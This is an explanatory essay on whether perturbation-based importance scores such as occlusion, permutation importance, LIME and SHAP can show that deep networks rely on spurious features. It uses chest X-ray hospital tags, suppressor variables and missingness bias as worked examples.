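# Can perturbation-based feature importance show that a deep model relies on spurious features?

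## Spurious features and the argument from agreeing importance scores

A perturbation measure scores one part of a machine learning model's input by altering or removing it and recording how much the model's output or error changes. Developers and auditors use these scores to check whether deep neural networks rely on spurious features, because nobody can read a network's millions of parameters as a rule. A spurious feature predicts the correct answer in the training data but has no stable or meaningful connection to the task. For example, a hospital's tag in the corner of a chest X-ray can predict pneumonia because some hospitals treat more pneumonia than others, but the tag is not a symptom. When several importance scores agree about such a feature, or agree with a simpler model that people can read, practitioners often treat the agreement as confirmation. Whether this is justified depends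 on five assumptions about the scores, the data and the choice of features to test.

### How a classifier comes to use a spurious feature

A classifier assigns each input to a category. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, the correct answers that come with the training examples. Training rewards only this match, so if a tag and a cloudy patch in the lung both predict "pneumonia", the classifier may learn to use either or some mixture of the two. A crisp printed tag can be much easier to learn.

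Ordinary testing does not reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature. Developers usually split one collection of data at random, train on one portion and test on the rest, so a tag that predicts the label in training also predicts it in the test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "shortcut" for a decision rule that passes such tests but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. A test on similar pictures could not show which of these the network had learned. It had learned location,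 and it did no better than guessing once the experimenters controlled for location.

The best-known medical case has the same structure. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without the image, gave an AUC of 0.861. They also trained a network to identify the hospital from the radiograph. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the radiographs from these two institutions, and one of its strongest cues was a metal token that technicians place in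 the corner of the image.

Their pneumonia network, trained on the pooled data, scored 0.931 on new radiographs from the same two sources and 0.815 on radiographs from Indiana. Taken alone, that drop is weak evidence, because the Indiana set held only 39 cases of pneumonia and its patients were all outpatients. But the network also scored lower within each of its two sources (0.805 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 at the NIH), where knowing the hospital does not help rank patients. The researchers also ran a cleaner experiment, with sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two institutions. When the rates were equal, the resulting network scored 0.739 on radiographs from those institutions and 0.732 on radiographs from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.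 That pattern is hard to explain unless the network used the hospital of origin. Zech and colleagues could not fully determine which features of the image carried that information.

A cue can also stop predicting the label without any change of hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so drains are common in radiographs that carry that diagnosis. Untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, have no drain. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In their own tests of MedCLIP, a model trained on radiographs and medical reports, the gap was much smaller (0.840 against 0.812), though some of the drain labels used in that comparison turned out to be wrong.

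Whether the drain is spurious depends on the definition. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, use the word for cues whose link with the label tends to change as real-world data shift. A drain may well go with a collapsed lung in every hospital, so it might not be spurious by this definition. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ask instead whether the feature has a meaningful connection to the process that generates the data, and they add that only domain expertise can settle this. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that even a perfectly accurate account of what a model uses presents a printed marker and a diseased lung in the same terms. Importance scores can therefore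 show at most that a model relies on a feature, and someone who knows the subject has to judge whether that feature is spurious.

### Scores from changing the input

The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had almost seven million parameters, and a radiologist would learn nothing from reading them one by one. But anyone with access to the network can run it again on an altered input and see whether the output changes.

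Suppose a network assigns a 90% probability of pneumonia to a radiograph with a tag in the corner. When an auditor covers the tag with a grey square and runs the network again, the probability falls to 55%. The tag's score for this image is the difference, 35 percentage points. If the auditor slides the square across the whole image and records the change at each position, the changes form a map of the regions that most affected the prediction. This method is called occlusion. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes its use on brain scans.

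The usual measure for tabular data, such as patient records with one column per variable, is permutation importance. The auditor shuffles the values in one column among the patients and leaves the other columns unchanged. If the model uses that column, its errors should increase. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) reports such a test on a neural network that predicts heart attacks. Shuffling the angina column lowered the network's recall, the share of true cases it identifies, by 0.15. Shuffling age lowered recall by 0.105, and shuffling smoking status lowered it by only 0.015. Taking the last figure as proof that the network ignores smoking is one of the inferences at issue here.

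Two other measures, LIME and SHAP, often appear alongside these. LIME blanks out many random combinations of features in one input and fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory, and its all-purpose version, KernelSHAP, also queries the model on altered inputs. All these methods are appealing because they need only inputs and outputs, so they apply to almost any model.

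### The inference and its five premises

A natural check is to run several importance measures and compare them. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, advise clinical researchers to complement SHAP with LIME, permutation importance and other methods to "confirm robustness". Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026), in *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction*, report that SHAP and permutation importance both rank questionnaire answers, age and a blood marker at the top, and they present the use of several such tools as a reason to trust the model's clinical insights. Their model combined simpler classifiers, but people reason about deep networks in the same way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) calls consensus among explanation methods a "sanity check".

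Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) make a more careful version of the argument in *XALIGN*. They hold that agreement is "stronger evidence" that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, and they deny that it proves the model's learned relationship correct or causal. This seems right, but it leaves open how much stronger the evidence is and whether it is strong enough to support a conclusion about a particular suspect feature.

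Applied to such a feature, the inference comes in two forms:

- The alarm: several measures rank the suspect feature high, so the model relies on it.
- The all-clear: several measures rank the suspect feature low, so the model does not rely on it.

"Relies" here means that the model's output would change if the feature changed and everything else stayed fixed. A mistaken alarm (a false alarm) may lead developers to discard a sound model or to spend months repairing a fault it does not have. A mistaken all-clear (a miss) may put a model that reads hospital tags onto a ward. Both forms need premises that connect the ranking to the verdict:

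1. The scores track reliance.
2. The perturbation removes the feature and adds no new evidence.
3. Other correlated features neither distort the score nor stand in for the removed one.
4. The measures fail for different reasons.
5. The harmful feature was among those tested.

An importance score may not match what the model relies on, even though premise 1 sounds almost like a definition. It sounds that way because a perturbation measure changes a feature and records the effect on the output. Adebayo and colleagues compared scores with reliance by planting tags and other artificial signals in training images. Some of the scores they tested pointed to a signal even in models that demonstrably did not depend on it. Those scores came from gradients, which measure sensitivity to tiny changes. The result therefore shows that premise 1 needs testing, but not that occlusion or permutation has the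 same flaw.

The grey square over the tag shows the problem with premise 2. It removes the tag, but it also adds something that may not have appeared in any training radiograph. Munroe and colleagues warn that the output may then change because the altered image is unusual. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a similar problem. They studied a component of an image network that, in 123 of 200 chest radiographs, gave the corner where hospitals stamp text more than twice the average weight it gave the centre of the image. When they masked the text with a flat patch, the weight on that corner rose because the patch itself stood out. When they filled the corner with realistic tissue texture instead, the weight fell in 158 of the 200 images. They measured weights inside the network, and a diagnosis might have changed less, but auditors who use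 occlusion insert the same kind of patch.

Premise 3 can fail because an importance score is too low or too high. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) gives the familiar caveat that if two features carry nearly the same information, shuffling one may barely hurt the model, which can use the other, so the score is too low. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) describes the opposite risk. Shuffling one of two correlated columns also breaks up their natural combinations, and a model that uses both may then make errors that inflate the score. The hospital radiographs show how serious the problem of one feature substituting for another can be. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions each, and on average about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. An auditor could therefore cover the metal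 token and see no change even though the network ranks patients by hospital.

Agreement between importance scores adds little unless premise 4 holds. Occlusion and LIME can both put grey squares into images, so if the squares distort one method's scores, they may well distort the other's. Methods can also agree by chance. In a table with ten columns, two measures that ranked the columns at random would put the same one first a tenth of the time. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026) criticizes existing measures of consensus because they quantify overlap without testing whether it exceeds chance.

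Premise 5 matters when somebody extends the all-clear from one feature to all of them. From low scores for the tag, an auditor might conclude that the model ignores the tag. Concluding that the model uses no spurious feature at all is a much larger step, but people who ask for an audit usually want that conclusion. Zech and colleagues found that a network could separate Mount Sinai's emergency radiographs from its inpatient ones without a single error. They noticed only after going through the images by hand that the emergency department's system stored its radiographs with the colours inverted. Nobody would have listed inverted colours as a suspect beforehand. The alarm avoids this problem because it concerns a feature that somebody has already named and tested.

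### Why a readable model joins the comparison

Doubts about premise 4 are one reason to look for a different type of check, and a transparent proxy model seems to offer one. This is a readable model, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with one weight per feature, that stands in for the deep network. Its user can look up the suspect feature's weight directly, without perturbing any inputs. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping readable models as a benchmark wherever they predict about as well as the opaque one.

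Such a comparison can reveal conflicts that the scores alone would hide. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues compared three kinds of importance score with if-then rules for a model of credit risk. The scores and the rules agreed on savings below 100 Deutschmarks, but on whether an applicant had other instalment plans, the three scores agreed with one another and the rules contradicted them. However, a program could extract those rules directly from the credit model because it is a collection of decision trees. A deep network has no such branches to extract, so the practitioner has to train a separate model to imitate it, and a weight in that model is evidence about the network only to the extent that the imitation is accurate.

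## What it means for a model to rely on a spurious feature

An auditor who reports that a network "relies on the hospital tag" could mean that the tag predicts the diagnosis in the data, that the network's output changes with the tag, that the network would be less accurate without the tag, or that the tag will cause mistakes at another hospital. People often treat these four claims as one. Premise 1, that importance scores track reliance, is plausible for some of these meanings and false for others.

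### Four claims about a feature and a model

Let S be the suspect feature, R the rest of the input, Y the label and f(S, R) the model's output. The four claims are then:

- Association: S and Y are statistically dependent, so knowing S changes the probabilities of the labels.
- Output dependence: f(s, r) differs from f(s′, r) for some values s and s′ of the feature and some fixed r.
- Accuracy dependence: the average error rises when S′, a value taken at random from another example, replaces S.
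- Harm under changed conditions: in some setting that differs from the training data, the model's average error is higher than it would be with S held at a neutral value, such as "no tag".

Output dependence is reliance in the strict sense. Accuracy dependence and harm both require it, because a model that ignores S makes the same errors whatever S is. Apart from that, none of the claims implies another. Occlusion tests output dependence on one input at a time, and permutation importance estimates accuracy dependence. Neither method measures association or uses data from the new hospital.

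A feature can easily be associated with the label without the model using it. A network that receives only images cropped to the lungs cannot respond to a tag in the corner, however well the tag predicts pneumonia. Even a network that receives the tag may not use it. For this reason, *UNMASK* (2026), a procedure for auditing text classifiers, screens features for signs of use before testing them further.

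As an example of output dependence alone, suppose an image's brightness is unrelated to pneumonia but shifts the network's predicted probability of pneumonia by up to two percentage points. If no patient's probability, at this hospital or any other, is ever that close to the diagnosis threshold, brightness affects the output but never changes a diagnosis.

A feature can cause harm even when it is not associated with the label and the model's accuracy does not depend on it. Suppose a table of patient data has a column that is 0 in every training example. Zero times any weight is zero, so ordinary training never corrects the weight on that column, which may keep its random starting value. Shuffling the column replaces zeros with zeros, so its permutation importance is exactly 0. But a later patient with a 1 in that column may get a badly wrong prediction.

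A less contrived case comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found that a bird feeder is visible in about 15% of the training images labelled "hummingbird", and part of one in another 15%. A classifier can learn what hummingbirds look like and also learn to treat a feeder as evidence of one. This may not lower its accuracy on the usual test, where feeders appear with hummingbirds. But when Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, four ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeder. They call a spurious feature harmful only if it can trigger the label by itself. They point out that people also use context to become more confident, so some dependence on a feeder may be harmless.

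### A feature that predicts nothing and still matters

Accuracy dependence can hold without association, which has caused a long dispute about what importance scores mean. For example, suppose a model estimates the weight of the jam in a jar, Y, from the total weight, X1 = Y + D, and the weight of the empty jar, X2 = D. Y and D are measured as deviations from their averages, and they are independent, each with variance 1. The model computes f = X1 − X2 = Y, so its squared error is 0.

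X2 carries no information about Y, because a heavy jar can contain a lot of jam or a little. Now shuffle X2, so that each jar gets the empty weight D′ of some other jar. The prediction becomes Y + D − D′, which is wrong by D − D′. Because D and D′ are independent, the average squared error is the sum of their variances, 1 + 1 = 2. The permutation importance of X2 is therefore 2, although X2 on its own predicts nothing. (Shuffling X1 gives 4.)

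Statisticians call a feature like X2 a suppressor because it improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to work out whether a reading is high for that patient. In photographs, lighting or weather could be suppressors.

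Methods other than permutation also assign importance to suppressors. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for many methods on a similar problem with two classes and two features. The suppressor's permutation importance is zero only when the noise in the two features is uncorrelated, and it grows as the correlation strengthens. SHAP, LIME and several gradient methods also give the suppressor a non-zero score. Considering only the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, because the best model can give the suppressor more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

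### Whether the high score is an error

Haufe and colleagues think that, for most purposes, a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They call this requirement the statistical association property. They argue that people who use importance scores to find faults in a model or to make scientific discoveries already assume that it holds. A doctor who sees "age" near the top of a list of important features will conclude that age is related to the disease.

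Their best argument is that acting on a high importance score can make a model worse. Suppose that Y is a job applicant's ability, D is the effect of a protected attribute on a test score, X1 is the test score and X2 records D. An auditor sees a high importance score for X2, concludes that the model discriminates and deletes the column. But the model used X2 only to remove the attribute's effect from the test score, so deleting it brings that effect into the predictions. The best remaining linear model is X1/2, which has a squared error of 0.5 instead of 0 and an output whose correlation with D is about 0.71 instead of 0.

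Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give the opposite answer in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output and distinguish those inputs from the real-world features they record. On this interventional reading, a score should measure how the output changes when somebody sets an input to a different value, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. Typing the wrong empty weight into the jam model changes its output, so the score of 2 is correct.

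This separation also explains a remark that otherwise seems contradictory. Haufe and colleagues write, about an example with the same structure, that interventions on the suppressor would not affect the output at all. They mean a change in the world, such as pouring the jam into a heavier jar, which raises X1 and X2 by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. A perturbation measure changes X2 and leaves X1 alone, which no change of jar could do.

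For an audit of reliance, the interventional reading seems right, since changing X2 alone changes the jam model's output. The dependence can also do harm. If a new worker resets the scale to zero with the empty jar on it, then X1 = Y, but the model still subtracts D, and its squared error rises from 0 to 1. Holding X2 at its average would bring the error back to 0. A method that scored X2 at zero because it is unrelated to Y would have hidden this weakness.

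If features are checked one at a time, the association requirement can also exclude features that are informative only in combination. Let X1 and X2 be independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let Y be their product. Y is independent of each feature alone, but the two together determine it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a product of two features to argue that checking association one feature at a time is not enough, even though it avoids the problem with suppressors. Wilming and colleagues also note that they studied only a linear problem, and that real suppressors will seldom be perfectly unrelated to the target.

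Haufe and colleagues do show that a high score does not justify the usual conclusion that the model relies on a spurious feature. X2 does not predict the label in the training data, so it is not spurious by the usual definition, even though the model relies on it. For a hospital tag, the auditor can check the association separately by comparing how often pneumonia occurs with and without the tag, but this does not show what the network uses the tag for. It could use the tag as a clue to the diagnosis, to correct for differences between the hospitals' scanners, or for both.

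### True to the model or true to the data

A related dispute concerns features that predict the label but that the model never uses. It arose over SHAP, which estimates the model's average output when only some of the features are known. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values drawn from the data without regard to the known ones, while the observational version draws values that tend to occur with the known ones.

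Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that copies the first of its two inputs, f = X1. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is ½ above its average. Interventional SHAP attributes the whole ½ to X1. Observational SHAP attributes ¼ to each input, even though the model ignores X2, because anyone who knows X2 can infer X1 and therefore the output.

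Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing with a linear model trained on a survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. They gave the model age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Interventional scores for BMI were zero, but observational scores were nonzero because BMI is correlated with features the model used.

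Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that neither version is right in general, and support this with two experiments. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default on a loan. The researchers reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the feature that had the highest score. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking than the observational one, so the interventional ranking is the one a rejected applicant would want. In the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model they trained tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it could miss a gene that mattered. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. They conclude that scores should be "true to the model" when the question is about the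 model and "true to the data" when it is about nature.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this choice a source of controversy. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that being true to the model means considering it apart from the setting where people use it, which doesn't help in judging its effects on real populations. For instance, a lending model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity can still reject one ethnic group far more often if it uses postcodes, but an interventional score for ethnicity would be zero.

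That objection is fair, but it asks for a different audit. If a network ignores the printed tag and recognises the hospital from the exposure of the image, a score that is true to the data can blame the tag. Developers who then removed the tag from every image would have changed nothing. When the question is whether the model relies on a named feature, the score should be true to the model, and a separate comparison of outcomes between hospitals or groups can show whether the model treats them differently. (Being true to the data would not satisfy Haufe and colleagues either, because the observational version of SHAP also gives suppressors a non-zero score.)

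### Who decides that a feature is spurious

Even a perfect measure of how much a model relies on a feature would not show that the feature is spurious. In statistics, a correlation is usually called spurious if it arises by chance or because a third variable causes both. Scores computed from the data and the model cannot in general establish this. Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. In their simulation, 100 grams of carbohydrate raise the reading as much as diabetes does. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are therefore less likely to be diabetic, so observational Shapley values count carbohydrates as evidence against the disease. Someone who did not know how the test works might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's corrected score for carbohydrates is zero, but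 to compute it they had to supply a diagram of which variables cause which.

Knowing that a correlation is non-causal is not always enough to show that it is spurious, because a non-causal correlation can still be dependable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon's phase affects both, and neither affects the other, but a model that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well. In a survey that began with 65 papers, they found that very few machine learning researchers defined "spurious" causally. Researchers instead objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, that would not hold on new data, that a person would not use, or that would be harmful to use.

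These objections do not always apply together. A network that diagnoses a collapsed lung from the chest drain is arguably using something irrelevant to the condition, yet a radiologist who noticed the drain would draw the same inference. The more serious objection is that the network may miss untreated patients. Recognizing this problem requires knowing when doctors insert drains.

Even a stricter definition of spuriousness requires judgement. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) proposes measuring how sufficient a feature is for a label, which is roughly how likely the label would be to appear if the feature were introduced. A feature is non-spurious only if it is sufficient in every context. The paper acknowledges that this may be too strict for language, where context can change the effect of any word. For example, "good" does not make a film review positive when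 it comes after "not".

In practice, people decide whether a feature is spurious. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a visual feature "core" if it is always part of the object's definition and "spurious" if it only tends to appear with the object, like fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. They took five features that an image network used for each of 232 ImageNet categories and showed each feature to five paid workers, along with a definition of the category. By majority vote, the workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious. Singla and Feizi then added noise to the relevant parts of the images and measured how much accuracy fell. For "drake", a male duck, noise on any of the spurious features lowered a standard network's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, while noise on any of the core features lowered it by less than 5. The noise experiment shows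 that accuracy depended on those regions, but their classification as spurious rests only on the workers' judgments.

These judgments can be wrong, and some require expertise. In the hummingbird study, one researcher marked 337 features as spurious, and a second reviewer's disagreements reduced the list to 322. Judging a shadow on a radiograph, unlike telling a feeder from a bird, takes a clinician. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends that developers use clinical expertise to flag variables that accompany an outcome because of how hospitals work but are implausible causes of it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an automated way to find suspicious patterns in a model's weights without labels, but the user must still make a "domain-informed judgment" about which ones to remove.

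### Why "outside the box" is a poor substitute

Expert judgement is expensive, so researchers sometimes use bounding boxes instead. ImageNet's test photographs come with these boxes, which are rectangles that people have drawn around the object named by the label. If the regions most important to a classifier's prediction lie outside the box, the researchers infer that the classifier is using a spurious feature.

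Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a score in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. The networks they studied divide an image into 196 square patches and can run with one patch missing. The researchers removed each patch in turn and recorded the fall in the network's confidence. They then divided the largest fall outside the box by the largest fall inside it, and took a ratio above 1 as a sign of spurious correlation. The method found some convincing cases, including images in which a watermark mattered more than the object.

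It also produced high ratios for other reasons. Among correctly classified images, "space bar" had one of the three highest average ratios for all three networks, reaching 4.99 for one of them. The box surrounds only the bar, but the keys around it distinguish it from a strip of plastic. In one photograph of rapeseed, the box covers a few plants, and the rest of the field counts as "outside" although it is rapeseed too. The ratio is also biased upward for small objects. A ping-pong ball may occupy a single patch, and the largest of the falls from the other 195 patches would often exceed the fall from that one even if the network had no preference for the background. Consistent with this, the average ratio for one network was 0.88 when the box covered at most 40 patches and 0.51 when it covered more than 120.

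Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures reliance on anything outside the annotated region, which is only a proxy for reliance on spurious features. They also acknowledge that they have not checked the score against cases where the true answer is known. Tracing the object's outline instead of drawing a rectangle made little difference for most images, and it could not show whether a table tennis player is a legitimate clue that a ball is present.

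The substitute can also fail in the other direction, by treating spurious features as legitimate. A watermark printed across the object lies inside the box, and the finger under a sticking plaster may too. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the workers' judgements to all 1,000 categories and counted 630 spurious features among 5,000. Some of the 630 were in the foreground of the images. Other spurious features have no specific location. The inverted colours of Mount Sinai's emergency radiographs, for example, affected every pixel, inside and outside any box a radiologist might draw.

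## What occlusion, permutation and related measures compute

The result for a given feature depends on which score the auditor computes. On the same radiograph, occlusion can give a hospital tag a score of zero while SHAP gives it a high one, even when both are computed correctly. Most of these scores also depend on what the auditor replaces the feature with. The replacement can add new evidence, contrary to premise 2.

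### Three choices behind every score

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that three choices are enough to describe 26 published methods: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it tracks, and how it summarises the changes.

The first choice arises because most models cannot run with an input missing. An image network needs a number for every pixel, so "removing" the tag means overwriting its pixels. Let D be the set of all features of an input x, S the subset left unchanged, and r the replacement values for the rest. The model then computes f(x_S, r) instead of f(x).

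For the second choice, let u(S) be the quantity the auditor tracks when only the features in S remain. It could be the predicted probability of pneumonia for one patient, or the model's average error over a dataset, negated so that a larger u is better.

The third choice turns u into one number per feature. The simplest way is to take a single feature i out of the complete input and record the loss:

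a_i = u(D) − u(D without i)

Occlusion and permutation importance both use this formula. Occlusion replaces the feature with a constant and measures the change in one prediction, whereas permutation importance replaces it with values from other examples and measures the change in error across all examples.

Covert and colleagues also count a feature as removed only if the model's output no longer depends on the feature's original value. Blurring doesn't meet this condition, because large shapes such as mountains remain recognizable. If an auditor blurs a large tag and the output doesn't change, the reason may be only that the network can still detect the tag.

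### The formulas

The occlusion score is f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the input with the chosen region set to r. A positive score means the probability is higher with the original region than with the replacement, and a negative score means the opposite.

Some researchers, including Singla and Feizi, add noise to the region instead. The altered input is x + σ·m·z, where x is the original input, m is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, z is a random number for each pixel, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Weak noise has the same defect as blurring, so a low score may only mean that σ was too small.

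With a vision transformer, a program can remove a region of an image without choosing a replacement value. The network cuts the image into small squares, often 16 pixels wide, and converts each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. Because the later layers can process any number of tokens, the program can delete a region's tokens after the network has added the positions, then run those layers on the tokens that remain. The score is f(all tokens) − f(all tokens except those of region i). If the region covers only part of some squares, the program usually deletes their tokens too, which removes slightly more than the auditor intended.

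The statistician Leo Breiman proposed permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Suppose there are N examples with inputs x_1 to x_N and labels y_1 to y_N, and L(y, f(x)) is the error of model f on one example. The average error on the original data is E = (1/N) Σ L(y_i, f(x_i)). If E_j is the average error after the auditor shuffles column j, the importance of that column is E_j − E, averaged over several shuffles.

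Because this score measures the change in error, it depends on the test data as well as the model. Suppose half of the patients have pneumonia, the tag appears on 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and the model diagnoses pneumonia whenever it finds a tag. The model is wrong for 10% of patients. Shuffling makes the tag unrelated to the disease, so the error rises to 50% and the importance is 40 percentage points. At a hospital that puts tags on half of the sick and half of the healthy, the same model's error is 50% both before and after the shuffle. The importance is therefore 0, although the model uses only the tag and the shuffle changes the diagnosis of about half the patients. An auditor measuring reliance should record how often the output changes as well as how much the error rises.

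LIME and Shapley-type scores average over many removals. LIME fits the formula b_0 + (the sum of b_i over the regions left visible) to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Each b_i is the score of one region. The user chooses how much weight each copy gets in the fit.

SHAP estimates a quantity called the Shapley value. Imagine adding the features to an empty input one at a time in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in u when that feature arrives:

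φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ u(S with i) − u(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, |S| is the size of S, and the sum runs over every set S that lacks i. The scores add up to u(D) − u(nothing), the difference between the actual output and the output with every feature removed. With 20 regions there are more than a million sets, so programs estimate the scores from a sample of them.

These measures are closely related. Covert and colleagues proved that LIME, without its usual penalty on large scores, reproduces the others if the user picks the right weights for the inputs. Giving weight only to the complete input and the copies with one region missing produces the one-at-a-time score that occlusion uses, and another weighting produces the Shapley value.

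Methods can give the same feature different scores because they summarize the model's outputs differently. Suppose a network gives a 10% probability of pneumonia when a radiograph has neither a tag nor a cloudy patch, and 90% when it has either or both. If a radiograph has both, covering the tag alone leaves the output at 90%, so the tag's occlusion score is 0, and so is the patch's. The Shapley calculation averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. The tag adds 80 percentage points if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its score is 40. LIME also gives 40 if it weights all four combinations of tag and patch equally.

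Both results are correct. Changing the tag would not affect this prediction, but it would change the prediction for a patient with clear lungs. An auditor who took the zero to mean that the model never relies on the tag would therefore miss the problem. Occlusion can still find it if the auditor also tests radiographs with a tag and no cloudy patch.

In the table, a local score concerns one prediction and a global score concerns the model's behaviour on a dataset.

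| Measure | Scope | Tracks | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Local | Output | Would this prediction change if the region held the replacement value? |
| Noise in a region | Local or global | Output or error | How much does corrupting this region change the prediction or lower the accuracy? |
| Token removal | Local | Output | Would this prediction change if the network received nothing from this region? |
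| Permutation importance | Global | Error | How much worse would the model do on this dataset if each example had another example's value? |
| LIME | Local | Output | How much does keeping this region add, on average, across many partly hidden copies? |
| Shapley values | Local, or averaged over a dataset | Usually output | What share of the gap between this prediction and an empty input's goes to this feature? |

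Averaging has a drawback when the altered copies look unlike the training data. If LIME keeps or removes each region with equal probability, a typical copy is missing about half of the image, which was true of no radiograph in the training set.

### When the model reacts to the mask

Suppose x° is the radiograph that the technician would have taken without the tag, and x′ is the actual radiograph with a grey square over the tag. The occlusion score is then a sum of two effects:

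f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − f(x°)] + [f(x°) − f(x′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the tag, which the auditor wants to know, and the second is the effect of the square on the network's output. Auditors seldom have x°, so they can measure only the sum of the two. A drop of 20 percentage points could come entirely from the square, which would be a false alarm. If the tag and the square each raise the probability by 20 points, the score is 0 and the auditor misses the tag.

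Researchers call this distortion missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, with a vision transformer of similar size. They removed 16-pixel squares from each photograph, blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping the corresponding tokens for the transformer.

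When the researchers blacked out a random half of each photograph, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Scattered black squares look like a crossword, so the mask had added evidence for a category that the network knew. Once about a quarter of the image was gone, the ResNet's new predictions were mostly unrelated to its original ones. Its predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least conspicuous parts first. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

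The bias affected LIME's explanations. Jain and colleagues computed them with eight mask colours, setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured how much the two lists of top-ranked regions overlapped. On the ResNet, the lists overlapped little more than random lists would. Two auditors using different mask colours could therefore have attributed the same prediction to different parts of the photograph.

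Dropping tokens made the transformer's explanations agree perfectly, but only because there was no colour left to vary, so the agreement doesn't show whether the explanations were right. In a second test, which gives better evidence, the researchers removed the top-ranked regions and counted how often the prediction changed. The ResNet's own LIME explanations did no better than random ones. On the transformer, removing the regions ranked highest by its own explanations changed the prediction faster than using explanations made for a second transformer, for the ResNet or at random.

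The same fault can occur with numerical data. Suppose a column records which of two scanners a hospital used, coded as −1 and +1 with an average of 0. If the model's output is the square of that value, it is 1 for every patient. An auditor who replaces every value with the average sees the output fall to 0 and wrongly concludes that the scanner matters. Shuffling the column correctly leaves the output unchanged, because it uses only values that occur. Covert and colleagues explain that filling in the average is justified when the model is linear and the features are independent, but neither condition usually holds for deep networks.

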